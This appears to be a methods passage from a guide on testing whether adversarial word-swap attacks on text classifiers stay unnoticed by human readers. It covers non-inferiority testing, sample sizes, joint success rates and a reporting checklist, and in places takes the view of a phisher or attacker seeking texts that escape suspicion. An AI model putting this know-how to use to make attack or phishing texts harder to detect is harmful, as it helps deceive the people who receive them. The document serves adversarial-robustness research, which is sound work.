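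A non-inferiority test addresses the question directly. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain the method for medical trials, where it shows that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. For text attacks, let $p_A$ be the suspicion rate for attack texts, $p_U$ the rate for untouched texts and $\Delta$ the largest acceptable rise. The test starts from the unfavourable assumption and tries to reject it:

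$$H_0: p_A - p_U \ge \Delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: p_A - p_U < \Delta$$

With $n$ judgements per group and a 5% chance of wrongly passing an attack whose true rise is exactly $\Delta$, the attack passes if

$$\hat p_A - \hat p_U + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A) + \hat p_U(1-\hat p_U)}{n}} < \Delta$$

The left-hand side is the highest rise still compatible with the data. If ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, the observed rise for TextFooler in the graded survey was 4.1 points, with 603 ratings per group. The upper limit is 7.9 points, so TextFooler would pass with a 10-point margin and fail with a 5-point one. Choosing the margin after seeing the result would be misleading.

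#### Choosing the margin

*Superiority and non-inferiority*, another article on medical trials, argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters in practice. For a phisher, a rise in suspicion from 21.4% to 26.4% means losing about 6% of the recipients who would otherwise have suspected nothing, and a 10-point rise means losing about 13%. A platform that wants to know whether its users can spot an attack might choose a different margin.

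As a rough comparison from medicine, *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among trials that compared proportions, or 20% of the rate in the comparison group. With a baseline of 21.4%, a 5-point margin is 23% of the baseline and a 10-point margin is 47%. In relative terms, the 10-point margin would be looser than those of at least three-quarters of the trials.

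Researchers can also report the smallest margin the attack would pass, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does for its own measure. Readers with stricter or looser standards can then judge the result themselves. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets a main margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale and also gives results for 5 and 7.

#### Non-inferior or equivalent?

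An equivalence test is stricter because it also rejects texts that do much better than the comparison. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a hidden statistical watermark for language-model output, used one with a 5-point margin. Three annotators compared the same model's answers with and without the watermark for each of 6,000 questions in five languages. No language showed a significant difference in preference, but only four passed the equivalence test, with Arabic narrowly failing.

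In Arabic, however, annotators preferred the watermarked answer 201 times and the ordinary one 181 times out of 1,000. Arabic failed the equivalence test because the data could not rule out a preference for the watermark of more than 5 points. It would have passed a non-inferiority test, which is enough for someone who only wants to show that the watermark doesn't make answers worse. A non-inferiority test is also enough for an attacker, who doesn't mind if readers suspect the attack texts less often than human ones, but a tester who needs texts that resemble real customer writing should test for equivalence. *TextSeal*'s comparison included no human writing, so it can show whether the watermark makes answers worse but not whether the answers seem human.

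#### Careless studies pass more easily

Schumi and Wittes warn that carelessness tends to help a non-inferiority trial succeed, because most mistakes make the groups look more alike. If half the readers click at random, a true 8-point rise in suspicion is measured as 4 points. The disagreement in the graded survey suggests that noise is a serious problem for this kind of study even when readers try.

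To address this, the study should include a small check group of texts with a known flaw, like the one suggested earlier for testing detectors. If readers don't suspect these texts more often than untouched ones, a pass is not evidence that the attack is natural. A subtle flaw makes a better check than gibberish, which even inattentive readers would notice. Researchers should also include attention checks and report the result both with and without the readers who failed them.

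Small increases in suspicion can also add up when each new attack is compared only with the previous one, a problem Schumi and Wittes call "biocreep" in drug trials. If three successive attacks each raise suspicion by 4 points over the one before, all of them might pass a test that allows a 5-point increase, even though the last is 12 points worse than human writing. Every study should therefore compare the new attack with untouched text as well.

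### How many judgements the study needs

With equal groups, the standard formula for the number of judgements per group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_U(1-p_U) + p_A(1-p_A)\,]}{(\Delta - d)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the true rise in suspicion that the researchers expect. For a 5% one-sided error rate, $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of passing an attack that deserves to pass, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842. With the 21.4% baseline from the survey of 378 readers, no true rise and a 5-point margin, this gives

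$$n = \frac{2.487^2 \times 2 \times 0.214 \times 0.786}{0.05^2} \approx 830$$

The formula gives 445 per group for an example with rates of 90% and the same margin, error rate and power. The sample-size program *artbin* gives 457, so the approximation is close. The next table shows how the required sample size changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Judgements per group |
|---|---|
| 5-point margin, no true rise | about 830 |
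| 10-point margin, no true rise | about 210 |
| 5-point margin, 2.5% error rate | about 1,060 |
| 5-point margin, baseline suspicion of 50% | about 1,240 |
| 5-point margin, true rise of 2 points | about 2,400 |

The last row matters most for planning, because few attacks leave suspicion unchanged. An attack that adds 2 points to the suspicion rate is acceptable under a 5-point margin, but showing this takes nearly three times as many judgements as for an attack that adds none. With only 100 judgements per group, a study could not rule out a rise of up to 9.5 points, even if it found identical suspicion rates.

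Three groups of 830 judgements make 2,490 in total, which 166 readers could provide by judging 15 texts each. Tonni and colleagues paid $0.13 per sentence, so for short texts the judgements would cost about $325 before platform fees. That is low enough that cost doesn't justify running a tiny study.

These figures assume that judgements are independent. Different readers' answers about the same text are usually correlated, so rating a text again adds less information than rating a new one. If three readers judge each text and their answers correlate at 0.3, the study needs 1.6 times as many judgements, or about 1,330 per group. Using one reader per text is more efficient for comparing groups.

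Answers from the same reader are also correlated, since some people suspect nearly everything. Giving every reader the same number of texts from each group largely balances this out, but the analysis should still account for both readers and source texts, for example by repeatedly resampling them.

Researchers can use simulation to estimate the sample size a complicated design requires. Pfründer and colleagues fitted a model to 386 attack sequences from a pilot, then generated 1,000 artificial datasets for each possible sample size and counted how often their test found the effect. They repeated this with smaller effects because pilot studies often overestimate effects. In one version of the simulation, 456 sequences gave 93% power to detect the effect seen in the pilot, but detecting an effect half as large with at least 80% power required about 1,216 sequences.

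### Measuring success, validity and naturalness together

Passing a non-inferiority test shows that the attack's successful texts are natural enough, but not how often the attack works. The most useful single figure is the joint success rate:

$$\text{joint success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that fool the victim, keep the label and escape suspicion}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Multiplying three separate rates can give a very different answer. Suppose that an attack fools the victim on 90% of attempts, that readers give 72% of the successful texts the original label, and that 40% of the successful texts escape suspicion. The last two figures are close to the overall results for the nine word-level attacks. If validity and suspicion were independent, the joint rate would be

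$$0.90 \times 0.72 \times 0.40 \approx 26\%$$

But the same three rates are compatible with any figure from 11% to 36%. The figure is 36% if every unsuspected text also keeps its label. It is 11% if all the invalid texts look natural, because then only 12% of the successful texts are both valid and unsuspected.

Whether the product is higher or lower than the true rate depends on the attack. A swap that turns "romantic ride" into "sappy motorbike" damages both meaning and naturalness, so the product is too low. A language model that replaces "perfect" with "terrible" produces a natural text with the wrong label, so the product is too high. This may happen with BAE and CLARE.

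Readers should therefore answer the label question and the suspicion question about the same texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked each participant both questions and released the data, so other researchers could calculate how often texts met both conditions. The comparison of human- and machine-made word swaps partly combined the conditions by assessing naturalness only for texts that had kept their sentiment. Its figures imply that TextFooler fooled the victim model and kept the sentiment on about 92% of attempts, compared with 28% for people. But it measured naturalness as an average loss in points, which doesn't show how many of those texts would have escaped suspicion.

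As with labels alone, a random sample of the successful texts is enough to estimate the joint rate. If an attack succeeds on 900 of 1,000 attempts and 100 of 300 sampled texts pass both questions, the joint rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Readers should answer the same two questions about the untouched texts, because they mislabel and suspect some of those too. In the survey of 378 readers, participants correctly labelled 88.8% of untouched texts and did not suspect 78.6%, so between 67% and 79% passed both tests. If an attack had a 90% success rate and its texts were as good as the originals, its joint rate would be only 61% to 71%. Without the results for untouched texts, a joint rate of 60% could look like a failure when it is close to the best possible.

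### Reporting checklist

A report on a human study of naturalness should include:

- the exact claim, the intended readers and setting, and the date when the researchers fixed them;
- the number of attempts, the attack success rate and the average number of texts the attack tried per attempt;
- how the researchers sampled the successful texts, with every exclusion and its reason;
- how they produced the plain rewrites, including the model, settings and full prompt;
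- who the readers were, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and how well they knew English and machine-written text;
- the full instructions, including anything about how common altered texts were, and the wording of every question and answer;
- confirmation that the groups were hidden and that no reader saw two versions of one text;
- suspicion rates for untouched texts, plain rewrites, attack texts and the check group;
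- the margin and the reason for it, the upper limit on the rise in suspicion, and the sample-size calculation;
- how the analysis handled repeated judgements by the same reader or of the same text;
- the joint success rate, with the share of untouched texts that passed the same two questions;
- separate results for each label and each direction of error;
- a random selection of attack texts, and the anonymised judgements if the readers have agreed to their release.
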